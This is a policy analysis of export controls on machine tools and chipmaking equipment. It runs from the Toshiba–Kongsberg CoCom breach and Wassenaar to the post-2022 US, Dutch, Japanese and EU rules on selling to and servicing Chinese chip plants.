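The worst known breach of CoCom's rules began after John Walker, an American whose spy ring sold Navy secrets to the KGB, gave Moscow information showing that American forces could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. This noise comes partly from pressure changes around the blades and partly from the blades cutting through the wake of parts that stick out from the hull. More precisely shaped blades make less noise, but cutting their curved surfaces takes an unusually capable milling machine, which the Soviet Union looked for in the West.

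Early in 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet foreign trade organisation, contacted Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine's catalogue included the MBP-110, a propeller milling machine with nine independently controllable axes and a price of $4 million to $5 million. Kongsberg Trade, a Norwegian company belonging to the state-owned arms maker Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, agreed to supply the numerical controllers, along with software for designing and cutting propellers.

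The parties signed five contracts in 1981. In the first, the Japanese trading company C. Itoh agreed to deliver four milling machines and provide servicing and spare parts for five years. Toshiba Machine later admitted that it had used C. Itoh, its regular export broker, to avoid making licensing officials suspicious. Kongsberg Trade signed one contract with the Soviet buyer for controllers and servicing and another with Toshiba Machine, which would install the controllers before shipment. The last two contracts promised Wako Koeki a finder's fee from each manufacturer.

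CoCom's list covered a nine-axis machine, so an honest application would have needed every member's consent. On 19 May 1981 Toshiba Machine instead applied to export a "TDP 70/110", a model that did not appear in its sales brochures. The application described a two-axis machine, which CoCom's rules allowed, for an electric utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg also gave its government false papers. No Japanese inspector questioned the application or noticed that the machine on the dock did not match the permit. At least some of the equipment went to a naval shipyard near Leningrad.

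The companies acted as if they expected no one to check. They shipped the machines straight to the Soviet Union instead of routing them through a third country to hide the destination. Over eighteen months, Japanese and Norwegian engineers travelled there six times to install the machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to test them. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four more propeller machines, these with five axes.

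Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed nothing until 1985. According to the Japanese account, Wako Koeki's Moscow manager, Kazuo Kumagai, threatened that December to reveal the sales unless someone paid him to keep quiet. Nobody paid, and he wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had put the story together from clues. A Detroit newspaper made the case public on 27 April 1987.

This was a failure of enforcement more than of the rules. In 1987 Japan had 34 inspectors for CoCom controls and Norway had six licensing officials, while the US Commerce Department's export licensing office had 488. Too few staff may not have been the only problem in Japan. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) alone licensed exports, and a Japanese newspaper reported that a MITI employee had given Toshiba Machine a memo on how to evade the rules. In an earlier case, MITI had let a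 Japanese shipbuilder sell the Soviet Union a floating dock that could lift 80,000 tons, although Japan's Defense Agency had warned of its military uses.

### Punishment and reform

In Japan, the president of Toshiba Machine resigned, and so did the chairman and the president of its parent company, Toshiba, although there was no evidence that the parent had known of the sales. MITI barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with the Soviet bloc for a year and barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools there for three months. In March 1988 a Tokyo court imposed the $15,000 fine on Toshiba Machine and gave two of its executives suspended prison sentences. The fine was far less than one percent of the price of a single machine, so the trade ban must have hurt the company much more.

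The Japanese government also raised the maximum prison term for such violations from three years to five and the maximum trade ban from one year to three. It planned to increase the number of inspectors to 80. A new council would review sales of machine tools, advanced computers and chipmaking equipment to the Soviet bloc. Nearly three years after the scandal, the National Academies found Japan's controls far more rigorous and visible than ever before.

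Norway closed Kongsberg Trade, prosecuted its manager for giving false information, and stopped all support for the equipment already in the Soviet Union. Ending support may have mattered more than the trial, because complicated machines need software, parts and advice. The government also reviewed Kongsberg's export licences back to 1970 and proposed a law with heavier penalties, random checks inside companies and about 50% more licensing staff. The law would also give prosecutors ten years to bring a case instead of two. The two-year limit on a 1981 contract would have expired before anyone outside the deal had heard of it.

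Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. The machine tools contained no American goods or technology, so American export law did not cover their sale, and Congress sought to punish the companies by restricting their access to the US market. An amendment by Senator Jake Garn proposed to ban imports from both corporate groups, including the parent companies, for two to five years. The Reagan administration opposed it, fearing that other countries would retaliate and that CoCom's members would become less willing to take part. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other large American companies lobbied against it because they depended on Toshiba's products. Congress put a milder version into the trade act of 1988. It barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trade for three years but excluded the parent companies only from US government contracts.

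The Norwegian police investigation also led to France. According to a list attributed to the police, machine-tool makers in France, West Germany and Italy had sent the Soviet Union many machines with Kongsberg controllers since the mid-1970s. Not all of these sales were illegal, since many of the machines had only two or three axes. But French police arrested four executives of Forest-Liné, which had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for aircraft bodies and turbine blades. So the Toshiba Machine managers who said that French firms were already selling such equipment were at least partly right.

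### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare over the next fifteen to twenty years to compensate. That is more than a thousand times the price of the four nine-axis machines, which had cost perhaps $20 million together.

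Other American estimates were hard to reconcile with one another. Senator Jesse Helms said NATO could once hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away but could now hear them only from 10. Representative Duncan Hunter said the detection range had fallen by half. Another estimate was that adapting American detection equipment could cost more than $10 billion. The Japanese government disputed the American view of the damage altogether.

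We have good reason to doubt the largest claims. American officials first thought that the Soviet Union used the nine-axis machines for submarine propellers, but later concluded that it used the five-axis machines for submarines and the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers. If so, the machines that mattered most, the five-axis ones, arrived only in 1984, which left little time to change the fleet before the scandal broke. The police list also includes French machines with four or five axes that went to the same shipyard in 1975 and 1976 to make propellers.

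The Soviet Union had also made progress of its own. Wrubel mentions three new classes of attack submarine that were 100 times quieter than older ones. A better propeller cannot account for all of that, because hull shape also affects how much noise the blades make. Walker's information may have been worth more than the machines, since it gave the Soviet navy a reason to work on noise.

The machines probably helped. The Soviet Union went to a lot of trouble to get them, and a shipyard is unlikely to want eight propeller machines it does not need. But nobody has separated their effect from that of the earlier French machines, the stolen secrets and Soviet engineering, so the estimate of seven to ten years is best read as an upper limit.

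### Wassenaar keeps the lists and drops the veto

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, when its members no longer saw Russia as an enemy and wanted to trade with it. They kept their controls in place until the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in July 1996. Russia joined the new body, which now has 42 members, but China has never belonged to it.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The Soviet bloc and other communist states | No named country |
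| Changing the list | All members must agree | All members must agree |
| Selling a listed item to the target | Other members can refuse, except for less sensitive goods | Each government decides alone |
| Informing other members | Before the sale | After the decision, and only for some items |
| Penalty for a member that breaks the rules | None | None |

Wassenaar's members promise to control the goods on the list, to refuse sales that they themselves judge would add to instability, and to tell one another about some of their decisions. They have no rule against undercutting, so one government may approve a sale the day after another refuses it.

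The members share limited information about their exports. The dual-use list has a basic part and two smaller ones for sensitive and very sensitive items. In 2002 the basic part held 76% of the items, and members did not have to report exports of these. They reported approvals for the other items only twice a year, so a government could learn of a rival's sale long after the machine had arrived.

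Since the list can change only by consensus, a minority can also keep old controls in place. In 2001 most members wanted to drop controls on general-purpose microprocessors and greatly loosen those on computers, but they could not reach consensus, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 107-235*. Members did agree on changes to the controls on chipmaking equipment and its materials from 1997 to 2000. Half of these changes loosened or removed controls, and only a third added new ones.

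### What auditors found in China in 2002

The clearest early evidence on how this worked for chipmaking equipment is *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO staff spoke to more than 170 people in government, industry and universities, and visited fabs and laboratories in China. They concluded that Wassenaar had not affected China's ability to buy chipmaking equipment. The United States was the only member concerned about these purchases.

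In 1986 China's chipmaking was seven to ten years behind America's. In 2002 GAO estimated the gap at two years or less. The most advanced fabs in China had equipment for 180-nanometre chips, while the best commercial fabs elsewhere made 130-nanometre ones. The US Defense Department thought this overstated China's progress, but it cited a study that used industry data from 1997, while GAO had collected its own data in 2001.

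Wassenaar's list covered equipment for making chips of 500 nanometres and below. American, Japanese and European officials licensed machines for China that were at least two generations more advanced than this threshold. American officials said they aimed to keep China two generations behind the state of the art, but no regulation mentioned such a goal, and the three departments in charge of export controls denied it was policy.

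GAO did find examples of backfilling. In May 1998 the US government refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell a deposition machine to a research institute in Hebei, fearing military use. Such machines can make chips for missiles and satellites. The institute bought an equivalent machine from Aixtron in Germany, and a US diplomatic protest did not undo the sale. The German government had broken no rule, because Wassenaar left the decision to each member. Under CoCom, if the machine had been among the more sensitive items on the list, Germany would have had to ask the United States first.

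In the other case, the Californian company ETEC lost a sale because its licence was delayed, not refused. SMIC had ordered a machine that writes circuit patterns onto masks, but American officials took so long over the licence that in 2001 SMIC cancelled the order and bought from Micronic in Sweden. The Commerce Department later let ETEC sell SMIC a more advanced model.

GAO could confirm only two of the six examples of lost sales that the industry offered, and these two do not show that allies undermined a strict American policy. From 1997 to 2000, American officials approved 65% of the licence applications for chipmaking equipment for China and returned another 26% without a decision, often because the applicant had not answered questions. Measured by value, they refused just 0.4%, so allies had few blocked American sales to backfill. China caught up mainly because all the producing countries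 were selling to it. To match its stated aims, the United States would first have had to refuse more of its own exporters' applications.

The United States also did little to find out what happened to the machines. Its licences limited what kinds of chips a fab could make and who could buy them, but for five years no American official in China had checked whether a buyer of chipmaking equipment met these conditions. The Chinese government decided when these checks took place, and about 700 checks on all kinds of goods were waiting. Since 1987, the Commerce Department had not studied whether foreign firms sold comparable equipment.

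GAO recommended that the government reassess its policy and develop new controls if they could work. The departments replied that their existing practice was sufficient. Six years later, the United States had a programme for approving trusted Chinese buyers in advance. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) warned that problems with the programme might limit the government's ability to ensure these buyers used the equipment as intended.

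### Matching lists without Russia

Russia's membership became a serious problem after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *EU updates dual-use control list*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that Russia has since used its veto to block updates to the Wassenaar list. The list therefore fell behind the technology, and a country under Western sanctions could help decide what Western governments controlled together.

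Wassenaar members can control more than the list requires. Governments that agreed on the blocked items began adding them to their own national lists without waiting for a vote. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden all did so, although their lists differed in wording, legal form and sometimes coverage. The informal understanding of January 2023 between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan also bypassed Wassenaar.

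In September 2024 the United States tried to make these separate lists work more like a system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added controls on quantum computers, some advanced chipmaking equipment, machines that print metal parts, and the technology for a new type of transistor used in the most advanced chips. Companies now needed a licence to export these items from the United States to any country. Officials would normally refuse sales to China and other countries of concern, normally approve sales to close partners, and judge the rest case by case.

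The rule also created a licence exception for partners, called Implemented Export Controls. Companies can send an item without a licence to a country that has put equivalent controls on the same item, and can re-export it from one such country to another. Officials expected more countries to adopt similar controls soon, according to *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule (2024).

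The Bureau of Industry and Security's public table, *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), shows which countries qualify for each item. In the version of 2 December 2024, Italy and Britain had qualified for every item from the start, and the Netherlands had just joined them. Japan qualified for the etching equipment and the transistor technology but not for the metal printers. South Korea was not listed, although it has its own makers of chipmaking equipment.

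The exception is a fairly small reward. Officials would normally approve licences for close partners anyway, so a country that matches the controls mostly saves its companies paperwork and waiting time. That may be enough for a government that already wants the controls, but it would not persuade one that expects its companies to lose large sales in China.

A government also qualifies to join by adopting equivalent technical thresholds in its control list, regardless of its licensing decisions. It does not have to consult the other governments before approving a sale to China. Matching lists can therefore close the gap left by narrower rules, but they do not prevent a repeat of the Emcore case.

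The European Union followed in September 2025. Until then, its common list had mostly reflected what bodies such as Wassenaar had agreed. The Commission added items that had failed to win unanimous support in those bodies but that EU members endorsed, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains. They included quantum technology, advanced computing circuits and equipment for making and testing chips, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The new list took effect in November 2025, and all 27 member states now share it.

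### What held CoCom together

CoCom's most useful power was its veto over exceptions, because it forced governments to discuss a sale before the machine left the factory. Neither Wassenaar nor the matching lists provide a similar veto. The veto worked only when a government asked for an exception, so it depended on national inspectors who could recognise a false application. In the Toshiba case, Japan and Norway had agreed to the right rules but lacked the people to enforce them. The same problem has returned since 2022, with machine tools reaching Russia despite Western bans.

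It is much harder to say how much technology CoCom kept from the Soviet Union, because nobody knows what the country would have bought if trade had been open. By one count that Wrubel cites, Soviet agents obtained 30,000 pieces of advanced equipment and 40,000 technical documents through illicit channels from the late 1970s to 1985. This shows that a great deal leaked, but it also suggests that the controls were an obstacle, since the Soviet Union would have had less need to smuggle what it could order openly.

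Some of the conditions that made CoCom possible no longer exist. Its members believed that the Soviet Union might attack them, and most had joined a military alliance against it. They have never agreed about China in the same way. The United States loosened its controls on exports to China in 1983, including those on equipment for making and testing electronics, while CoCom was tightening its controls on the Soviet Union. Dutch and Japanese officials worry more about China now than they did in 2002, but they still don't feel the fear that Western Europe felt during the Korean War.

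Washington also has less to offer or withhold. In the early 1950s Western Europe was rebuilding with American money, and the Battle Act put that money at risk. The producing countries don't need such aid today. They do need the American market, but threatening to restrict access to it is awkward, as the Toshiba case showed when American companies that depended on Toshiba lobbied against the ban.

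The biggest change is how much the controls cost. In the early 1980s, trade with the Soviet bloc made up 1.7% of American exports and between 2 and 6% of the trade of the larger European countries. Much of it was in goods that CoCom did not restrict, so governments could give up the restricted trade without much harm to their main industries. China looked like a similarly small market to toolmakers at first. Applied Materials made only about 2% of its revenue there in 2001, but already expected that share to reach 20% within a decade. A new CoCom for chipmaking equipment would require governments to let their allies veto sales to one of the industry's largest customers.

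## How do the rules of the producing countries differ today?

Without a veto like CoCom's, each producing country sets its own rules, and most of those that matter for China date from 2022 or later. The rules are now largely the same for the newest machines, but they differ much more for ordinary machines going to plants that make advanced chips, and most of all for repairs.

### The EUV refusal and the American rules of 2022

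The Dutch government needed no new rule to keep EUV machines out of China, because the Wassenaar list already covered them. It stopped granting licences for China in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research centre in Washington.

On 7 October 2022 the United States went much further. Its new rules require a licence to sell any buyer in China eleven types of machine that are useful only for advanced chips. Officials apply a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned companies, but judge applications case by case if the plant belongs to a company from a trusted country. Soon after introducing the rules, they gave South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers one-year authorisations for their plants in China.

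For all other American machines, the need for a licence depends on what the plant makes. The 2022 rules covered plants making logic chips of 16 nanometres or below, working-memory chips (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or below, or storage chips (NAND) with at least 128 layers. Such a plant faces a presumption of denial for every machine, including models that other Chinese plants can buy freely. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, whose 14-nanometre plants could no longer buy any American machines, while its 28-nanometre plants could still buy all but the eleven advanced types. BIS, the US export control agency, changed its definition of advanced chips in December 2024 and again a month later.

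American rules also restrict people. American citizens and companies had long needed a licence to help anyone develop weapons of mass destruction, even if no American goods were involved. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey from early 2025, explains that BIS stretched this rule by informing Americans that supporting advanced chip production in China could count as supporting such weapons, and therefore needed a licence. A year after stretching the rule, BIS exempted individual Americans who work for companies from close partner countries, so an American engineer at ASML has more freedom than one at a Chinese chipmaker.

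### The understanding of January 2023

In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the United States in restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. None of the three governments published a text, probably because they hoped secrecy would make Chinese retaliation less likely. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", since they still had to work out details.

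People who knew the terms of the agreement told CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan had promised to restrict advanced lithography machines and to stop their firms from replacing blocked American sales. CSIS inferred the other terms from the American rules and Dutch law, but the rules that followed only partly matched its guesses. It expected the agreement to cover all immersion lithography, but the Dutch at first restricted only the more advanced immersion machines. It also expected both countries to treat Chinese-owned and foreign-owned plants differently, but the published Dutch rule makes no such distinction.

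Kevin Wolf, who once ran export administration at the US Commerce Department, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the understanding did not restrict what Dutch or Japanese citizens could do for advanced Chinese plants. He said it also included no equivalent of the Entity List and nothing aimed at China's own production of chipmaking equipment. Dutch and Japanese companies would therefore still be able to supply goods and services that their American competitors could not.

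Japan acted first. Its trade ministry issued new rules on 23 May 2023 that took effect on 23 July, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. They cover 23 types of equipment, which Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) groups into cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and testing. The rules apply to every destination and name no target country, but exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, while sales to China need individual permits, as Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported.

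The Dutch rule followed on 1 September 2023, almost eleven months after the American one. Chinese chipmakers used the delay to stockpile machines. The rule, published in the Staatscourant (the Dutch government gazette) as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), covers some deposition machines as well as immersion scanners. As van Gerven pointed out in *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*, it therefore also affects ASM International, which makes deposition tools. The government expected 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that, though one licence can cover many machines.

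### Which scanners need a Dutch licence, and since when?

Accounts of the Dutch rules often give different dates for the same ASML machine, partly because the rules do not name models. They use two technical thresholds, and a reader has to work out which machines meet them.

One threshold in the Dutch rules is a smallest printable feature of 45 nanometres or less, calculated with the Rayleigh criterion and a factor k₁ of 0.25. An immersion machine, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 1.35, comes out at 193 × 0.25 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres, so it is covered. Without water the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, so a dry ArF machine cannot get below about 48 nanometres and is not covered. The Wassenaar list has the same 45-nanometre limit but uses a factor of 0.35, which puts the immersion machine at 50 nanometres, so the Dutch brought immersion scanners under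 this threshold by changing the factor.

The other threshold is overlay, which measures how accurately a machine places a new pattern on top of one it has already printed. Multiple patterning depends on this accuracy. The 2023 rule covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better. ASML guessed in its March *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that the rule would start with the NXT:2000i. Its June statement, quoted by Silicon Semiconductor, confirmed that only this model and later ones would need a licence.

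The NXT:1970i and 1980i are less accurate and remained outside the Dutch rule for another year. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) extended the rule to machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres from 7 September 2024. In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), ASML named the 1970i and 1980i as the affected models.

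| ASML machine | Dutch licence needed since | Which list covers it now |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Before 2019 (no licences for China since 2019) | EU list |
| Immersion, NXT:2000i and later | 1 September 2023 | EU list, since 15 November 2025 |
| Immersion, NXT:1970i and 1980i | 7 September 2024 | Dutch national list |
| Dry ArF | Not needed | None |

In October 2023 the United States itself began restricting exports of ASML's 1970i and 1980i to a limited number of advanced Chinese plants, on the grounds that the machines contain some American parts, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. For most of a year, ASML could therefore need permission from Washington, but not from The Hague, to ship a machine from the Netherlands. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty. The American rule does not apply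 if the exporting country controls the machine itself, so the decision returned to The Hague when the Dutch extended their controls in September 2024. ASML described the extension as a technical change.

Sales can also continue after a licence requirement starts. ASML had a licence to ship the NXT:2050i and 2100i during 2023. The Dutch government withdrew part of it around the end of that year, which affected a small number of Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). ASML had warned Chinese buyers not to expect these machines from 2024 on. The dates of September 2023, January 2024 and September 2024 can all be right, because they refer to different models or events.

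### What governments have added since

In October 2024 the Dutch government put a second group of items under national control, including machines that print metal parts, dry etching equipment and quantum computers (*Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik*, Staatscourant, 2024). Many of the items were also on the American list of September 2024, which is probably why the Netherlands qualified for the American licence exception by December.

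On 2 December 2024 the United States added 140 companies to its Entity List and claimed authority over more foreign-made equipment. According to CSIS, that equipment includes machines that South Korean firms ship from South Korea, though South Korea could get an exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), the next Dutch extension, took effect on 1 April 2025. It extended controls to more deposition and cleaning machines, to inspection machines that can find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on patterned wafers, and to software for optimising the patterns on DUV masks. It also covers any equipment that raises the hourly output of a controlled immersion scanner by at least 1%. Otherwise, a Chinese plant unable to buy another scanner could have bought upgrades for its existing ones.

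In November 2025 part of the Dutch list became European law. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists new entries, including lithography, dry etching, deposition and electron microscopes. But the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) kept the 1970i and 1980i, the scanner upgrades, the inspection machines, and some of the deposition and cleaning machines on the national list. So a German or Austrian competitor of a Dutch inspection firm does not automatically need a licence for the same kind of machine.

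The United States has suspended a rule that would stop firms on its Entity List from buying through subsidiaries. BIS issued the rule in September 2025, extending the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The suspension began that November and now runs through 10 January 2027, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports. It is part of a trade truce in which China put off export restrictions on rare earth minerals.

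The latest change to machine tool controls may be Japan's. *Japan officially implements new export control regulations on high-end machine tools* (2026), from the metals news service SMM, reports that since 16 August 2026 Japan has required case-by-case approval for its most precise five-axis machines. It also lists maintenance and remote technical support as controlled items. If this is correct, Japan now restricts repairs more for machine tools than for chipmaking equipment.

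### Six governments compared

The table shows the rules each government applies to its own exporters and leaves out American claims of jurisdiction over foreign-made goods. The entries for South Korea and Taiwan depend mainly on CSIS's survey from early 2025.

| | Machines covered | Scope | Licensing policy for China | Components | Servicing | Limits on citizens abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
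| United States | Listed types, plus any machine for an advanced plant | Countrywide for the most advanced types; otherwise by plant or named company | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned advanced plants | Restricted like the machines | Licence needed at advanced plants | Licence needed to support advanced chipmaking, with exemptions |
| Netherlands | EU list and a longer national list | Every destination outside the EU; no company list | Case by case | Special parts for most listed machines | No general ban; some parts and upgrades need a licence | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
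| Japan | 23 types added in 2023 | Every destination; simpler for 42 | Individual permits, reportedly without a presumption of denial | Only if listed | No general ban | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Germany | EU list | Every destination outside the EU; no company list | No announced presumption of denial | Only if listed | No general ban | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
| South Korea | Lists of the international regimes | By item; limited powers over named buyers | No announced presumption of denial | Only if listed | No general ban | A separate law protects industrial technology |
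| Taiwan | Lists of the international regimes, some stricter for China | By item and by named company | No announced presumption of denial | Only if listed | No general ban | Separate laws restrict help for China's chip industry |

The licensing column is the least reliable, because governments do not have to announce how strictly they review applications. When the Dutch government extended its rule, it stressed in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that officials would judge each application and that this was not an export ban. But officials can review applications case by case and still deny all of them, as they have for EUV machines. CSIS notes that if the Dutch switched to a presumption of denial, they might never publish the change. Japan's policy is also uncertain. CSIS relies on a July 2023 Reuters report for the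 claim that Japan would not presume denial, and officials may have become stricter since.

A Dutch or Japanese rule that covers every destination is often weaker in effect than an American rule that covers China, because the Dutch or Japanese rule applies only to listed machines, while the American rule for advanced plants applies to any machine. The scope column can therefore make the Dutch and Japanese rules look stronger than they are.

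### Where the powers come from

American officials have the widest choice of controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restrict a type of item, a named buyer, a use or a service, and combine these restrictions for a single country. BIS can do this by issuing a rule, without going back to Congress.

The European Union has a common list of goods that need a licence, but national officials decide who gets one. Under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, member states can also control extra items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Staatscourant shows that the Dutch used this article, arguing that advanced chips could contribute to sophisticated weapons. CSIS had expected them to use Article 4, which covers unlisted goods that might help to make weapons of mass destruction. Article 9 gave them a firmer basis for a general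 list, since they did not have to connect each scanner with a missile or a nuclear programme. A Dutch decree already allowed the minister to use this power, so parliament did not have to pass a new law, although ASML had thought it would.

Article 9 lets a government add machines to a control list, but not companies. According to CSIS, the EU and its members have no equivalent of the Entity List and must use sanctions to target a particular buyer. EU sanctions require a unanimous vote. The Dutch government can therefore refuse to license a listed scanner for a Chinese chipmaker it distrusts, but it usually cannot block the sale of an unlisted machine unless there is a link to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

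Other EU member states do not have to copy the Dutch list. Under Article 10 of the regulation, a member state can require a licence for an item on another member's list, but only after telling the exporter that the item may be for a use that threatens public security. Germany's Carl Zeiss can send its lithography optics to ASML in the Netherlands without an export licence because a shipment within the EU does not count as an export. The German government therefore cannot block these shipments by refusing a licence, though it may be able to put pressure on Zeiss or the Dutch government.

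Japan imposed its controls under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, and its ministry only had to revise an ordinance. Japan also keeps a list of foreign end users, but it is for organisations involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military activities, so making advanced chips is not enough to put a company on it.

Export controls can also miss goods that a country's companies make abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of some chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that Japanese firms moved production of the chemicals to their South Korean subsidiaries. This was legal because Japan's rules covered only what left its territory. Production of chipmaking machines is harder to move than production of chemicals, but a toolmaker with foreign factories could try something similar.

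South Korea and Taiwan can restrict named end users, though less broadly than the United States can. CSIS found in early 2025 that no ally had publicly used such a power against Chinese AI and chip companies as the United States had. Taiwan has since added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted end users, in June 2025. Both governments also have laws outside export control that limit transfers of chip technology. South Korea has used its law on industrial technology many times to stop transfers to China, even when no weapons were involved.

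Missing legal powers therefore explain only some of the differences. Every government in the table can put more machines on a list, as the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023. It is less clear whether they can all control more services. CSIS says the allies apply controls on services only to weapons of mass destruction, but so did the United States until BIS decided that advanced chips could count as related to such weapons. An ally could try the same interpretation without a new law, though its courts might not accept it.

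### Repairs under European law

The servicing gap depends partly on an exemption in EU rules. These rules control technology, meaning the knowledge needed to develop, produce or use a listed machine. A general note in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) exempts the minimum knowledge needed to install, operate, maintain or repair goods that are not controlled or "whose export has been authorised". A similar note exempts the minimum software needed to maintain goods whose export has been authorised. The Dutch national list has used the same notes since 2024.

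An ASML engineer can therefore usually take the necessary knowledge to China without a separate licence if the Dutch government approved the sale of the machine. It is less clear whether this applies to machines that arrived before the 2023 rule. An NXT:2000i that reached China in 2022 is now a controlled machine, but no Dutch official authorised its export under that rule, so a strict official could argue that the exemption does not apply.

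Neither exemption covers spare parts. The Dutch list requires a licence for specially designed parts and accessories for the scanners, deposition machines and cleaning machines it covers, but its entry for inspection machines does not mention parts. The Dutch government therefore already has some control over servicing, since it could refuse to license parts for a 1980i without a new rule on services. ASML still services machines in advanced Chinese plants, so presumably either officials approve the parts it needs or enough repairs can be done without licensed parts.

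In 2025 the Dutch government also based its rule on the Strategic Services Act. The Staatscourant explains this only as a way to make the legal basis cleaner, not as a step towards controlling repairs. The list still covers goods, software and technology, and does not mention repair work as such.

### One plant and three suppliers

Suppose a Chinese-owned plant makes 7-nanometre logic chips, and its owner is on no government's list of restricted companies. The plant asks Lam Research of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan for machines. This example leaves aside, for now, American claims of authority over foreign-made goods.

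Lam needs a licence to sell this plant any machine, even one it sells freely to other Chinese customers, and should expect a refusal.

ASML can sell the plant a dry ArF scanner without a Dutch licence, unless officials have warned it about a weapons-related use, but it needs a licence for a 1980i. Dutch officials will ask who the end user is and what the machine is for. They may well refuse once they know that the plant makes 7-nanometre chips, though no published rule obliges them to. Tokyo Electron is in much the same position. It needs an individual permit for an etching machine only if the machine is on Japan's list.

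A year later, machines from all three companies break down. Although the plant bought its Lam etcher before October 2022, when the sale was legal, Lam may not send an engineer or a spare part, or give advice by video, without a licence that it is unlikely to get. ASML can repair the dry scanner freely. For a 1980i with a Dutch licence, its engineer can bring the knowledge needed for an ordinary repair, but a specially designed part needs another licence, as does an upgrade that would make the scanner at least 1% faster. Tokyo Electron can send an engineer because Japan does not forbid repairs at advanced plants, but the company may need a permit for any part or technology on Japan's list.

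Suppose the plant makes 28-nanometre chips instead. Lam can sell it ordinary machines and repair them; only the most advanced types remain off limits. The Dutch and Japanese licence requirements do not change, because they depend on the machine, not the plant. For this customer, the Dutch rule on the 1980i is stricter on paper than the American rule of October 2023, which covered the scanner only at certain advanced plants.

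## How much equipment has reached China through the differences?

In 2024, chip plants in China paid the five largest toolmakers $38 billion. Companies already on one of the US lists of restricted Chinese companies paid about $4 billion of that to ASML and Tokyo Electron. The $4 billion is the closest thing to a measure of leakage, although it includes some sales that American rules would have allowed and omits some they would have forbidden. Most of the remaining $34 billion paid for machines and services that all three governments were willing to let their firms sell.

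Both figures come from the investigation the House Select Committee published in October 2025. Its staff spent eleven months collecting records from Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron for the fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and the first months of 2025. They took the companies' figures as accurate and did not look for illegal sales. The five companies' fiscal years do not line up exactly, so comparisons between companies are approximate. The records are still valuable because they show who the customers were.

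Chinese purchases from the five companies rose by 66% between 2022 and 2024, reaching 39% of the companies' revenue. Some of the companies told the committee that customers elsewhere cut their spending in 2023, which let them ship Chinese orders that had been waiting since 2021 and 2022. Part of the growth therefore came from late deliveries rather than new demand. The total covers all plants in China, apparently including those owned by South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers.

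### Sales to restricted companies

The committee calls a company restricted if it, or a known parent or affiliate, is on any of three lists: the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits American investment, or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Of these, only the Entity List brings a licence requirement for exports. So when a Dutch firm sold to a restricted company, an American firm would not always have needed a licence to make the same sale.

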